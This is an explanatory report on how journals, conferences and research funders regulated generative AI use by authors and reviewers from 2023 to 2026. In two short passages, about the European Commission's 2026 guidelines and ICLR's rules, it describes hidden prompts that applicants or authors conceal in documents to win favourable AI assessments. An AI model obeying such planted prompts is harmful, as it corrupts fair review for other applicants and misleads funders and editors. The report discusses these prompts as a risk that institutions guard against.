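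Poor detection also weakens disclosure rules, since an author who leaves out the statement will probably not be caught. But disclosure rules let honest authors keep using a helpful tool if they report it in a sentence or two. Under a ban they must give it up, and admitting to using it would amount to confessing misconduct. Staiman warned that a hard line could make authors less open for this reason.

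Disclosure can also burden authors. Staiman thought it unrealistic to expect them to record every query, and compared it to documenting how they had used Google. But *Science* asked for the full prompt in November 2023, and the American Psychological Association required authors to upload the AI's full output. An author who had polished a paper over dozens of exchanges would have a lot to submit, which may be one reason *Science* and Springer Nature later exempted routine editing.

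### Why publishers stayed stricter on images

On 7 June 2023 *Nature* announced that it would not publish images or videos made with generative AI, although it still accepted AI text if its use was documented (Artnet News, *Scientific Journal ‘Nature’ Says No to Publishing A.I.-Generated Images and Videos*). The editors, quoted in infoDOCKET's *Why Nature Will Not Allow the Use of Generative AI*, said that editors and readers need to know where an image came from to verify it, and that image generators did not give access to their sources. They also objected that the tools did not properly attribute existing work. Another reason, given by Springer Nature, was that the law on AI-generated images remained broadly unresolved.

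*Nature* accepted AI-generated text even though these reasons apply to it as well. Its editors had noted in January that LLMs could not yet cite sources for what they wrote, and the ownership of generated text was no clearer than that of generated images.

A stronger reason is that images in a biology paper are often the evidence itself. Readers can check a chatbot's description of a result against the data, but a fake micrograph (a photograph taken through a microscope) replaces the data. In *Journal editors weigh in on AI in science publishing* (2023), Roger Colbran of the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* warned that new tools could create such images and that journals' image-checking software might struggle to detect them.

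That argument doesn't apply to flow charts, but most of the 2023 rules covered them. Elsevier prohibited authors from creating or altering any image with AI, including graphical abstracts (the small pictures that summarise a paper), unless AI imaging was part of the research method. Taylor & Francis still had a similar ban in April 2025 and listed computer code and formulas among the "images and figures" it covered, although the same policy supported AI coding assistance. A few publishers were less strict. Frontiers accepted AI-made figures if authors acknowledged the tool and checked that the figures reflected their data.

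In August 2026 Elsevier announced that it now distinguishes images by their role in a paper. Under *Generative AI policies for journals*, authors may use AI to make flow charts, timelines and schematic diagrams if they disclose it in the caption. They may also use it to plot data if the plot comes directly from the data by a reproducible method described in the paper. They may not use it to create or alter images that record observations, such as micrographs or X-rays, and must use established image-processing software even to adjust brightness. They still may not use general-purpose image generators for graphical abstracts. Zhang (2026) explains in *Updated generative AI policies for journals* that Elsevier made the change because conceptual diagrams serve a different purpose from images used as evidence. *Science* has kept its ban on AI-made figures.

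### One paper under four sets of rules

Suppose an author uses a chatbot to polish the introduction, write the code that analyses the data and draw a diagram of the experiment. The answers below are based on the wording of each venue's policy in January 2023 and at the end of that year.

| Venue | Date | Polished introduction | Analysis code | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* | January 2023 | No | Yes, if described in the methods | Only with the editors' permission |
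| *Science* | December 2023 | Yes, with the tool, version and full prompt | Yes, if described in the methods | Only with the editors' permission |
| *Nature* | January 2023 | Yes, if documented | Yes, if documented | No specific rule |
| *Nature* | December 2023 | Yes, if documented | Yes, if documented | No |
| *JAMA* | January 2023 | Yes, if reported | Yes, if reported in the methods | Discouraged, and only with a description |
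| *JAMA* | December 2023 | Yes, if reported | Yes, if reported in the methods | Discouraged, and only with a description |
| ICML | January 2023 | Yes, without disclosure | Outside the rule, which covered text | Outside the rule, which covered text |
| ICML | December 2023 | 2023 rule no longer in force | 2023 rule no longer in force | 2023 rule no longer in force |

In January 2023, submitting an introduction polished with AI would have been misconduct at *Science*. ICML also banned AI-written text, but it did not ask authors to disclose polishing. *Nature* and *JAMA* required a statement. By December, all three journals accepted AI-polished introductions. AI-generated diagrams had become harder to publish, because *Nature* banned AI-generated images in June.

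Under ACL's 2023 rules, an author could use AI to polish an introduction without disclosing it, but had to acknowledge a tool that wrote code. The conference chairs did not mention figures.

The code column leaves out an ambiguous case. If a chatbot wrote a program that plotted a graph from the author's data, the graph was arguably the product of both permitted code and a prohibited tool. The 2023 wording at *Science* and *Nature* did not settle whether such a graph was allowed. Elsevier's 2026 policy allows it if other researchers could reproduce it.

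### What authors risk by not disclosing

When *Science* lifted its ban, its new guidelines let editors decline to proceed with a manuscript if its authors had used AI inappropriately, a milder penalty than a finding of misconduct. Other publishers threatened similar consequences for failing to disclose AI use. Karger, a Swiss medical publisher, warned of rejection or a notice on the published paper, in line with its misconduct policy. The *BMJ* could reject or amend a paper over an inadequate declaration, and could screen papers with detection software before or after publication. Sage said only that it would take "appropriate corrective action". One journal policy quoted in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading* went further, allowing editors to reject or retract a paper if its authors could not supply the AI's output.

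COPE added undisclosed AI involvement to its grounds for retraction in 2025. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* quotes the new text, which recommends retracting papers for "any form of misrepresentation". COPE lists this as an example, alongside identity theft and fraud by paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake papers. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that the update was mainly a response to systematic abuse of peer review, such as by paper mills.

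Read literally, the new text would also apply to an honest author who forgot to mention that a chatbot had polished the introduction. That would be harsh, but editors can avoid it. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* sets out a workflow, based on COPE's guidance, in which a correction is enough for a small error that involves no misconduct and does not affect the conclusions. Failing to disclose polishing could reasonably count as such an error.

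Few authors have faced consequences under either policy. Glynn (2024), in an analysis updated in November 2025, examined 768 examples of apparently undeclared AI text in the academic literature. Publishers had corrected only a tiny minority after publication, often inadequately. Glynn believes the 768 are a small fraction of the total and that much of the rest may be undetectable, and urges publishers to enforce their rules at least in the cases they can detect.

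## Why did funders act first on reviewers, not applicants?

Journals spent early 2023 deciding how much of a paper a chatbot could write, but funders began with reviewers. A reviewer who pasted an application into ChatGPT broke a duty of confidentiality that funders already imposed, and put the applicant's ideas at risk. An applicant who drafted a proposal with ChatGPT broke no existing rule and mostly risked their own ideas. Between June and December 2023, several of the largest funders in the United States, Australia, the UK and Germany restricted reviewers' use of AI. They asked little more of applicants than to use it carefully and, in some cases, to disclose it.

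### How NIH came to act

In early April 2023 Greg Siegle, a neuroscientist at the University of Pittsburgh, heard another scientist at a conference praise ChatGPT as indispensable for reviewing NIH proposals, and other listeners nodded. A reviewer might paste a proposal's abstract, aims and research strategy into ChatGPT and ask for an evaluation, according to *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review* (Kaiser 2023). Siegle and colleagues warned NIH that allowing this would set "a dangerous precedent", and Kaiser thought their letter had probably helped prompt the agency's decision to prohibit it.

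On 23 June 2023, NIH banned reviewers from using LLMs or other generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques of them, in a notice titled *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited*. NIH presented this as a clarification of its 2021 confidentiality rules. It argued that a tool needs substantial detail from an application to produce a critique, and that AI tools give "no guarantee of where data are being sent, saved, viewed, or used". The rule also covered members of NIH's advisory councils. Reviewers who needed a particular technology for accessibility could request an exception, but had to tell the official in charge of the meeting before using it.

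The same day, NIH's Center for Scientific Review published a post, *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality*, about two imaginary reviewers. Dr Hal, daunted by the number of applications, fed them to an AI platform trained on biomedical papers and NIH-funded grants and used its assessment as a starting point. Dr Smith had read all the applications but was too tired to write, so Smith pasted their main sections into a public chatbot to get a draft to edit later. Hal had delegated part of the judgement, and Smith perhaps only some of the writing, but NIH prohibited both uses because they sent applications outside the review.

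Jake Michaelson, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of Iowa, called the ban a "technophobic retreat" in the *Science* story. He wanted reviewers to be able to use the tools to check whether they had missed something in a proposal, get help with work outside their field and soften comments that sounded petty. He would rather have his proposals reviewed by ChatGPT than by a lazy human. Mohammad Hosseini, an ethics researcher at Northwestern University, thought the ban was reasonable for the time being because the tools were new and the material was sensitive. Most of the uses Michaelson wanted would have required showing the application to the tool, so in mid-2023 they raised the confidentiality problem however useful they were.

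### The Australian reviews

Australia's two main public funders followed within two weeks. The National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC) told its reviewers on 29 June not to enter any part of an application into an AI system. The Australian Research Council (ARC), which funds most disciplines outside medicine, acted on 7 July after public complaints about its reviews.

In late June, ARC Tracker, an anonymous Twitter account run by a researcher, reported that some applicants had received reviews apparently written by ChatGPT. One review ended with "regenerate response", text that ChatGPT displayed below its answers and the reviewer had evidently copied by mistake. The suspect review was no longer in the assessment after the recipient's research office complained, according to Research Professional News' *Use of generative artificial intelligence by grant assessors could “compromise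 integrity”*.

That stray label is strong evidence about one review, but the evidence about the others is weaker. Some applicants pasted parts of their own proposals into ChatGPT and got similar appraisals, but two summaries of the same proposal will look alike whoever writes them. The person behind ARC Tracker admitted that some human reviewers also just repeat the proposal. The ARC declined to say whether it had found any use of AI.

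The Australian Research Council's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the ARC's grants programs* (2023) took effect immediately. In a passage quoted by Research Professional News, the ARC told reviewers they "must not use generative AI as part of their assessment activities". It would discard any review it suspected of breaking the rule and could impose penalties on the reviewer in addition to those imposed by their employer.

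ARC Tracker replied that telling reviewers not to use generative AI would not stop them, since the ARC had announced no way of checking. Researchers had already proposed letting applicants flag "zombie reviews", which merely repeat the application, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. This seems a better remedy than a ban alone, because applicants know their own proposals and have good reason to read the reviews closely, and the ARC could discard an empty review without proving that a chatbot wrote it.

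### What reviewers had already agreed to

Funders could move quickly because they only had to apply reviewers' existing duty of confidentiality to AI tools. NIH argued that the certification its reviewers signed already covered websites and AI platforms. It then rewrote the form, and reviewers now certify that they will not upload or share "content or original concepts" from an application or a critique with online AI tools.

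NSF set out its legal position in its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) of 14 December. Its reviewers serve as Special Government Employees, outside experts who count as federal employees while they do the work, so the disclosure laws and policies that bind NSF's own staff also apply to them. NSF said it would treat a forbidden upload as a violation of the reviewer's signed confidentiality pledge and of other applicable laws, regulations and policies. It was also protecting itself, because a leak of proprietary information could expose it to legal claims.

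In Australia, NHMRC (2023) cited the Privacy Act, the commercial confidentiality section of the act that governs it, and the Deed of Confidentiality that each reviewer completes. Wellcome, a British charity, relies on a confidentiality agreement with its reviewers.

Applicants had made no comparable promise about who or what wrote their text. They and their universities are responsible for its accuracy, and an honest applicant can meet that duty with or without a chatbot. At the ARC, a senior university official must certify that the participants are responsible for an application's authorship and intellectual content. That wording does not rule out drafting with AI, and the ARC only advised applicants to be cautious.

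### Where the data go and who does the thinking

A funder may restrict AI in review to control where applications go or to ensure that reviewers do the thinking themselves. A private tool, one that does not keep, share or train on what users enter, meets the first aim but not the second.

Reviewers' use of generative AI raises two separate concerns, which are whether the application stays confidential and whether the reviewer actually assesses it. A reviewer who submits a critique produced by an LLM on an offline laptop has leaked nothing but has not reviewed the application. Another reviewer might paste a difficult paragraph into a public chatbot to translate it, then write a careful assessment unaided. That reviewer has done the review but leaked part of the application.

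NIH's notice prohibited reviewers from using AI to do their thinking, but justified this only by the risk to confidentiality. Several scientists commented on NIH's blog that some models work offline and so do not breach confidentiality. NIH replied that it expected to "provide additional guidance". Its post about Hal and Smith gave a reason that also applies to offline models. NIH chooses reviewers for their individual expertise and opinion, whereas an AI system learns from what others have already published, so relying on one would make reviews more alike and less original.

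That second reason matters more now that private tools are easy to find. NIH (2026) reminded researchers in May that it still prohibits reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques. Confidentiality alone can no longer justify a ban that covers tools that keep data private.

NSF's rule was almost entirely about data. Reviewers could not upload any content from proposals or review records, such as panel summaries and funding recommendations, to "non-approved" AI tools. NSF regarded anything entered into a tool outside its firewall as entering the public domain. Reviewers could still enter public information, for example to ask a chatbot to explain a published method.

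The word "non-approved" implied that NSF might approve some tools later. NSF explained in a footnote that current tools did not meet its confidentiality standards and that it would revisit the memo as the technology changed. An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency had so far approved commercial chatbots only for use with public information (*National Science Foundation is looking to approve more uses of generative AI*). The spokesperson said NSF was exploring ways to run generative AI within its own data systems and planned to publish approved uses in its public inventory of AI applications.

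NSF did not explain in the memo how a tool would be approved, or address reviewers' use of offline models. On a literal reading, an offline model is a non-approved tool, but nothing leaves the reviewer's laptop, so NSF's reason for the rule does not apply. It is also unclear whether copying a proposal into a program on one's own computer counts as uploading.

The largest gap in NSF's policy is that it set no limit on how much of the assessment an approved tool could do. NSF did mention that the accuracy and sources of AI output are often unclear, but a reviewer could have an approved tool write the whole review without breaking the upload rule. Unless NSF added a separate rule, approving a tool, which looks like a data security decision, would also decide whether AI can judge proposals.

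### The UK funders' joint statement and its revision

On 19 September 2023 eight British organisations published a common position as the Research Funders Policy Group. Smith (2023), in *Research funders agree joint approach to generative AI in funding applications*, lists them:

- UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research
- The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR)
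- Wellcome
- Cancer Research UK
- The British Heart Foundation
- The Association of Medical Research Charities
- The Royal Society
- The Royal Academy of Engineering

Their statement, which the Usher Institute reproduces, barred reviewers from entering content from applications or reviews into generative AI, or otherwise using it to develop their critiques. The funders gave confidentiality as a reason and added that they valued reviewers' "unique perspectives". Applicants had to use the tools responsibly and lawfully, and were advised, as best practice, to acknowledge any AI output. Cancer Research UK published its own policy at the same time, which asked applicants to name the software and prompts they had used.

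The group revised the statement in June 2026. The table compares the 2023 text with the current *Funders joint statement*.

| Point | September 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of generative AI | None | Tools that create new content from a user's instructions |
| What applicants may do | Use AI responsibly and lawfully; no examples | Same condition, with eight examples, including translation, generating ideas, analysing data and writing an abstract |
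| What applicants may not do | No list | Fabricate data, plagiarise, breach data protection, misrepresent information, fake references, or generate an application or a section of one without human involvement |
| Acknowledging AI output | Best practice | Best practice, in the same words, with a reference to each funder's own declaration rules |
| Reviewers | Must not enter content from applications or reviews into AI, or use AI, to develop critiques | Must not enter applications into AI to develop reviews |
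| Funders' own use | Not mentioned | No AI for funding decisions; secure tools may process applications; no public tools |
| Differences between funders | Members may add restrictions | Members may "evolve beyond" the joint position |
| Signatories | Eight | Seven, without NIHR |

The funders said in their list of revisions that they had "reiterated" the rule for reviewers, but they had dropped the words that barred reviewers from using AI even if they did not enter an application into it. The joint statement no longer bars a reviewer from asking a chatbot to polish a review that contains nothing from the application. The group refers reviewers to each member's own policy, and some of those are stricter.

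The funders also announced that they may process applications with "enterprise data protected" tools, meaning private tools they have assessed for security, although reviewers may not enter the same applications into any generative AI tool. The difference is defensible because a funder can inspect a tool it has bought but not the tools each reviewer has installed. Still, it weakens the argument that confidentiality rules out all use of AI in the review process.

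Wellcome previously told applicants that its staff did not enter information from applications into AI tools. Its current *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* allows staff to do so for processing, such as checking whether an application is eligible or within a scheme's remit. Wellcome does not use generative AI to assess quality or to help make funding decisions. But an application outside the remit will not be funded however good it is, so processing can also affect which applications are funded.

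NIHR's name is missing from the 2026 statement. The group did not mention this among its revisions or explain it.

### UKRI's and Wellcome's own rules

UKRI published its own policy in September 2024, building on the joint statement. The version in force in July 2026, *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, allows reviewers to use generative AI only to refine their language. They may not enter any part of the application into a tool or ask it to understand, summarise or evaluate the application. They also may not speculate in their assessment about whether the applicant used AI.

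Unlike UKRI, Wellcome lets reviewers use AI for "side tasks" that do not involve entering the application into the tool, such as finding existing methods or checking whether anyone has already done the research.

Wellcome's permission to check for earlier research has a weakness, because a reviewer has to describe a new idea to find out whether anyone has tried it. A reviewer who types a one-sentence summary into a public chatbot discloses what may be the most valuable part of the application, even without entering the application itself. NIH's form avoids this problem by covering "original concepts" as well as content.

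Both funders divide applicants' uses of AI into substantive and minimal, and give the same examples. Substantive uses include developing hypotheses, interpreting data, comparing literature, writing code and generating an abstract. Translating, improving the English, formatting and cutting the word count are minimal uses, which applicants need not report. Wellcome requires applicants to declare substantive use on the form. UKRI expects applicants to be transparent, but describes its examples of substantive use as ones that "could be declared". The joint statement still recommends acknowledging "any outputs", which goes further than either member's policy.

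Neither funder lets a declaration affect the assessment. That promise probably encourages honesty, because research cited by the European Commission suggests that readers may score a text lower when they know AI helped write it.

If an investigation upholds an allegation of misconduct involving AI, UKRI can reject the application, indefinitely bar the person from applying or reviewing, end the funding for their research and reclaim unspent money from the organisation that holds the grant.

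### Germany, the European Commission and later changes in Australia

The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's largest research funder, took the same approach in September 2023 and then reversed it. The DFG's *Statement by the Executive Committee of the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft* (2023) barred reviewers from using generative models, and the only reason it gave was that the review process is confidential. Once tools existed that could keep an application confidential, that reason no longer justified a complete ban.

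In March 2026 the DFG's *Guideline on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Review Process* (2026) allowed reviewers to enter proposal content into three kinds of tool:

- a model installed on the reviewer's own device, with no cloud processing
- a system hosted by a trustworthy institution, such as a university
- a commercial service whose contract guarantees data security and stops the provider from using the data, if the reviewer also switches on the matching privacy settings

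The DFG then decided that reviewers may use AI to search the literature, suggest revisions or turn their own notes into full text, provided the notes already make the direction of the review clear. They may not let it generate substantial parts of a review without their own expert assessment. They must disclose what they used AI for, but they don't have to report aids such as grammar checkers and translation tools.

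The DFG shares NIH's concern about originality, warning that AI may rate work built on established approaches above research that could overturn them. NIH responds with a ban, while the DFG makes the reviewer responsible for every judgement. The DFG's approach is harder to enforce because nobody can see whether a reviewer wrote their notes before or after consulting a chatbot.

The Australian Research Council (ARC) also relaxed its ban, but by less. Its *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the ARC's grants programs* (2026), in force since 28 April, allows reviewers to use AI only to help with grammar, spelling, formatting and readability. They may not use it to form an opinion of an application, and the ARC will ask them about their use. NHMRC updated its policy the same day. In *Statement from the CEOs of ARC and NHMRC*, Wesselingh and Roessner (2026) advised everyone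 to treat whatever they enter into generative AI as potentially public.

The table shows how these rules apply to two reviewers who never send an application to a public tool. One uses an offline model to draft the critique, and the other uses AI to polish a critique they wrote themselves.

| Funder and date of rule | Offline model drafts the critique | AI polishes the reviewer's own wording |
|---|---|---|
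| NIH, June 2023 | No | No |
| ARC, July 2023 | No | No |
| DFG, September 2023 | No | No |
| NSF, December 2023 | Unclear | Probably only with an approved tool |
| DFG, March 2026 | Only from the reviewer's own notes, with disclosure | Yes |
| ARC, April 2026 | No | Yes |
| UKRI, as of July 2026 | No | Yes |

The European Commission has issued advice rather than rules. It first published guidelines on generative AI in research on 20 March 2024 (Agence Europe, *European Commission proposes guidelines for responsible use of artificial intelligence in research*) and has revised them twice. It recommends that researchers avoid using AI "substantially" when evaluating proposals, because errors and bias in the tools could lead to unfair treatment and unpublished work could leak.

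The European Commission tightened its definition of using AI "substantially" in review while the DFG and the ARC were loosening their rules. Its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2025) gave one example of substantial use, delegating the assessment. The 2026 edition added drafting the report and getting help to understand a paper's main elements. A reviewer who has AI write up their notes, as the DFG allows, may therefore be going against the Commission's advice.

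The 2026 edition also warns funders about hidden prompts, which are instructions that an applicant conceals in a document to get a favourable verdict from an AI tool. These prompts pose no danger when only people read applications, but funders that now process applications with AI have to guard against them.

### Why journals began with authors

Journals and funders differ partly because they use texts differently. A paper is a journal's product, which readers rely on for years, and its byline shows who is accountable for it. An application is a plan that a few people read to choose between projects. NIH wrote in its 2023 post, "We do not know, or ask, who wrote an application." The writer might be the lead scientist, a junior colleague or a professional grant writer. A funder that already accepts hired writers has little reason to object to prose written by a chatbot.

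In 2023, the DFG announced that using generative models in a proposal would count neither for nor against the applicant, but its press release, *AI and ChatGPT in Science and the Humanities*, asked applicants to disclose the use. By 2026, the UK group listed developing hypotheses and interpreting data as acceptable uses of AI in an application. *The Lancet* had barred authors from using AI for much the same tasks.

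Secrecy also matters more for a grant application than for a paper. A paper reports finished work that researchers want to make public, and many have already posted it as a preprint, whereas a rival who sees an application could run the experiments first. Journals also have confidential manuscripts to protect and made rules for their own reviewers, but researchers whose manuscript leaks have already done the work.

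Applicants who enter their own ideas into a public AI tool put their own information at risk. NHMRC warned them that they might not be able to control what happened to it, and left the choice to them. It also saw that AI could cut the time researchers spend writing applications and leave more for research. NSF encouraged applicants to disclose their use but did not require it, because it wanted to learn how they were using the tools before adding to their paperwork.

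Leaving applicants free to use AI still carried risks for other people. Chaitanya Baru, a senior adviser at NSF, said in December 2023 that a chatbot's ideas come from somebody else's data, so applicants who present them as original may be passing off other people's work. He said that generating an entire proposal "sounds like a very bad idea". A small test by NIH suggested that such borrowing would be hard to catch. The agency ran the AI-written opening of its June 2023 post through a well-known plagiarism checker, which found nothing.

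Funders left these risks to their existing rules on research misconduct, which apply whether or not the applicant used AI. Those rules cover dishonest applications but don't stop a researcher from using AI to submit a very large number of honest ones. NIH addressed that problem only in July 2025, with *Apply Responsibly* (2025).

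## What did journals and conferences allow their reviewers to do with AI?

Journals and conferences gave reviewers much less freedom to use AI than they gave authors. By September 2025 the *Science* journals had let authors write with AI for almost two years but still banned reviewers from using generative AI at all, as Hoch, the head of publication ethics at the non-profit publisher PLOS, noted in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (2025). Hoch also listed the risks behind such rules. Like the funders that restricted reviewers in 2023, publishers wanted to keep unpublished work confidential. They also worried that assessments would become less rigorous, that reviewers would present a chatbot's opinion as their own, and that paper mills would use AI to manipulate peer review faster.

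### The first rules at journals

In *AI use by peer reviewers*, posted for its journal *Earth Systems and Environment*, Springer Nature asked reviewers not to upload manuscripts into generative AI tools while it explored giving them access to safe ones. It warned that manuscripts might contain sensitive or proprietary information and that the tools could produce false or biased statements. It did not rule out using AI to help evaluate a paper's claims, but reviewers who did so had to declare it in their report.

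A 2024 article, *Generative artificial intelligence is infiltrating peer review process*, compared ten leading critical care journals and found that only one, Elsevier's *Lancet Respiratory Medicine*, had a statement on AI in peer review. That journal told reviewers not to use AI to help assess a paper, upload any part of the paper to an AI tool, or paste in their own comments to improve the language.

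Elsevier still gives its reasons in its *Generative AI Policies for Books and Commissioned Content*, which keeps the strict wording. Elsevier protects the reviewer's report as well as the manuscript because the report may contain confidential information about the manuscript and its authors. It also considers the critical thinking needed for a review "outside of the scope of this technology".

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Peer Review Among Top 100 Medical Journals*, measured how common such rules were. They took the 100 highest-ranked medical journals on Scimago, a public ranking, and searched their websites in June and August 2024. If a journal had no guidance of its own but linked to its publisher's, they counted the publisher's. They found that:

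- 78 journals had guidance on AI in peer review.
- 46 of the 78 prohibited it.
- The other 32 allowed limited use if reviewers kept the manuscript confidential and respected the authors' rights.
- 71 of the 78 barred reviewers from uploading manuscript content.
- 75 of the 78 gave confidentiality as a reason for their rule.

Of the 78 journals, 71 forbade reviewers to upload manuscripts to AI tools, so at least 25 of the 32 that allowed AI must have had this rule. Reviewers for those journals could perhaps use a chatbot to tidy a sentence, but not to work through the paper.

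Some of the 46 bans came from shared publisher policies rather than separate decisions by each journal. Elsevier and Cell Press, which it owns, prohibited AI in review, while Wiley and Springer Nature favoured limited use. Li and colleagues thought this split might explain most of the variation between journals. They also found that five journals had guidance that contradicted the ICMJE or WAME statements, which permit limited use. A reviewer who worked for several journals could therefore face different rules for the same task, and often had to look for them on a publisher's website.

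### What Elsevier and Springer Nature changed in 2026

In June 2026 Elsevier updated its *Generative AI policies for journals* to let reviewers use AI to improve the language and structure of their reports, which it had previously banned. Reviewers may also use AI to help with a background literature search. They may use only private tools, and they must name the tool and its purpose in the report unless they used it only to check spelling, grammar or punctuation.

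Elsevier still forbids reviewers to enter any part of a manuscript, even into a private tool, because doing so shares unpublished research with a third party. *Using AI in peer review with confidence* (Panda, 2026), an explanation for reviewers on Elsevier's website, extends this ban to the manuscript's data and findings. This narrows the permission to polish reviews with AI, because a useful review discusses particular results. For example, a reviewer might object that 40 patients are too few to support a claim about a drug, but would have to remove the details that make this objection useful before polishing it with AI.

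Springer Nature went further in August 2026. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) sorts uses of AI into three levels by risk instead of by type of tool, and applies the same levels to authors, reviewers and editors. It permits translating or clarifying a reviewer's comments, which it classes as low-risk. It also permits uses that may influence someone's judgement, provided there is human oversight and disclosure. It forbids delegating peer review to an LLM.

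Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* allows reviewers to use AI tools that are secure or approved by their institution, and says that "limited use of manuscript content may be acceptable" in them. The publisher also warned that some AI-text detectors keep what users upload and train on it. A reviewer who uses one to check a manuscript for AI writing could therefore leak the manuscript.

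The line between the middle level and the forbidden one is hard to draw. At the middle level, AI may contribute "to reasoning or critique", but reviewers must not delegate critique to it. Presumably a reviewer may ask AI for possible weaknesses and then judge each one, but may not copy the list. An editor can't easily tell from the finished report which of these the reviewer did.

Publishers also use AI on manuscripts. Hoch accepted that this might look hypocritical, but argued that a journal can run its own tools in a controlled environment, where confidential text does not become training data. Elsevier's head of generative AI policy, Inez van Korlaar, told Panda that the company was working on AI features for reviewers within its editorial systems. If it succeeds, the objection to sharing manuscripts with third parties will not apply to those features, and Elsevier will have to decide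 how much of the assessment AI may do.

### ICLR 2026 allowed AI with disclosure

Machine learning conferences tested their rules in public and on a much larger scale. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's most important, posts submissions and their reviews online, where outsiders can study them. For its 2026 meeting, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews.

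ICLR's program chairs allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed the use and took responsibility for whatever they submitted. The chairs derived both conditions from the conference's existing code of ethics, which provided for penalties, including the desk rejection of an offender's own papers.

The chairs did not ban reviews written entirely by an LLM, but warned that such a review could break the code by containing falsehoods or exposing a confidential paper. A reviewer who ran a model offline, corrected its mistakes and disclosed its role would apparently have complied. The chairs also treated hidden prompts in papers asking for a good review as attempted collusion, and said that if one worked they would hold the reviewer responsible as well as the authors.

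In November 2025 Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some of the reviews of a paper he had submitted, and he offered a bounty for an analysis. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, took up the offer. It examined 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Emi (2025) reported on the company's website, in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, that 15,899 reviews were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

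Pangram had a commercial interest in a high figure. Emi ended by urging conferences and publishers to adopt AI detection, and the program that produced the result was a new product, due for public release a few weeks later. But the company ran a sensible check by applying the program to ICLR's 2022 reviews, written before ChatGPT existed. The program classed none of them as fully AI-generated and wrongly classed about one in 10,000 as heavily edited by AI.

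This is good evidence that the program rarely mistakes purely human writing for a chatbot's, but weaker evidence that it can tell a review an LLM composed from one that a person thought through and an LLM rewrote. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often classed human reviews polished by an LLM as machine-written. ICLR allowed polishing, so the 21% does not measure how many reviewers broke the rules or let AI do their thinking.

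Emi argued that many reviewers had used AI to do more than express their own opinions. Otherwise, average scores should have been the same however much AI-generated text a review contained, but they rose with the amount. The suspicion is reasonable, but scores could also have risen because reviewers who rely on AI are more generous or less experienced than others, or because they reviewed different papers.

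ICLR's organisers responded the same month, saying they would use detection software only to find suspicious reviews, which area chairs would then check. Reviewers whose reports contained false claims or invented references could have their own papers desk-rejected. The organisers asked authors who had received such reports to send the evidence to area chairs confidentially.

ICLR's chairs wrote in a later retrospective that they had run two detectors on every review and notified area chairs only when both classed a review as entirely LLM-generated. Area chairs then considered this alongside other signs of a poor review, such as excessive brevity. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for low quality would lose their place in the reviewing pool. ICLR's chairs went no further because detectors were far from perfect and because they did not want to penalise reviewers whose judgements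 were sound but who had used an LLM to help with the writing.

ICLR therefore punished bad reviews regardless of how reviewers had produced them. This was fair to careful users of AI, but it did little to enforce the duty to disclose, since a reviewer who hid AI use and submitted a passable report was unlikely to be punished. The approach also depended on area chairs, whose work was disrupted midway through the discussion period when someone exploited a security flaw to publish the identities of many authors and reviewers. The organisers responded by assigning new area chairs to every submission.

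### The two policies at ICML 2026

In 2023 ICML let authors polish their writing with an LLM, but in 2025 it banned reviewers from using LLMs at all. For 2026 its chairs let reviewers and authors state which of two policies they wanted. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explained that any single rule would alienate a large part of the field. Some senior researchers had told the chairs that a total ban was unrealistic, while others had said that reviewers who delegated their work to LLMs damaged both the quality of reviews and authors' trust in the reviews.

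Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use LLMs at any stage, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Under the permissive policy, they could enter a submission into a private tool, ask it to explain concepts or find related work, and use it to polish their review. They could not ask it to summarise the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions for the authors, or outline or write the review. ICML's full rules include an example in which the reviewer reads the paper with an LLM's help, writes down a judgement and the reasons for it without the tool, and then uses the LLM again only to polish the text.

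The chairs defined a private tool loosely enough to include a consumer subscription whose user had opted out of having their data used for training. They admitted they could not realistically check which tools reviewers used, and said they would trust reviewers as they always had on confidentiality. Because they allowed AI polishing, they also could not use some detection tools to look for violations.

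The table compares these policies with the other rules in force in 2026.

| Rules | Enter the manuscript into a private tool | Polish the reviewer's own text | Ask AI for strengths and weaknesses | Disclose AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier journals | No | Yes, without content from the manuscript | No | Yes |
| Springer Nature journals | Limited use may be acceptable | Yes | Unclear, but AI may not replace the reviewer's critique | Yes |
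| ICLR | Only if it stays confidential | Yes | No specific rule | Yes |
| ICML, conservative | No | No | No | Not applicable |
| ICML, permissive | Yes | Yes | No | No specific rule |

### The surveys behind the two policies

The ICML chairs based the design partly on two anonymous surveys of reviewers from the 2025 conference. In November 2025 they wrote to 1,100 randomly chosen reviewers, and 150 replied. The survey asked them to choose between a policy that allowed limited use of LLMs but did not let reviewers enter the submission into them, and a more permissive policy that did. Several respondents asked why a complete ban was not an option. The chairs then wrote to 500 other reviewers, of whom 74 replied, and asked them to choose between a ban and the permissive policy.

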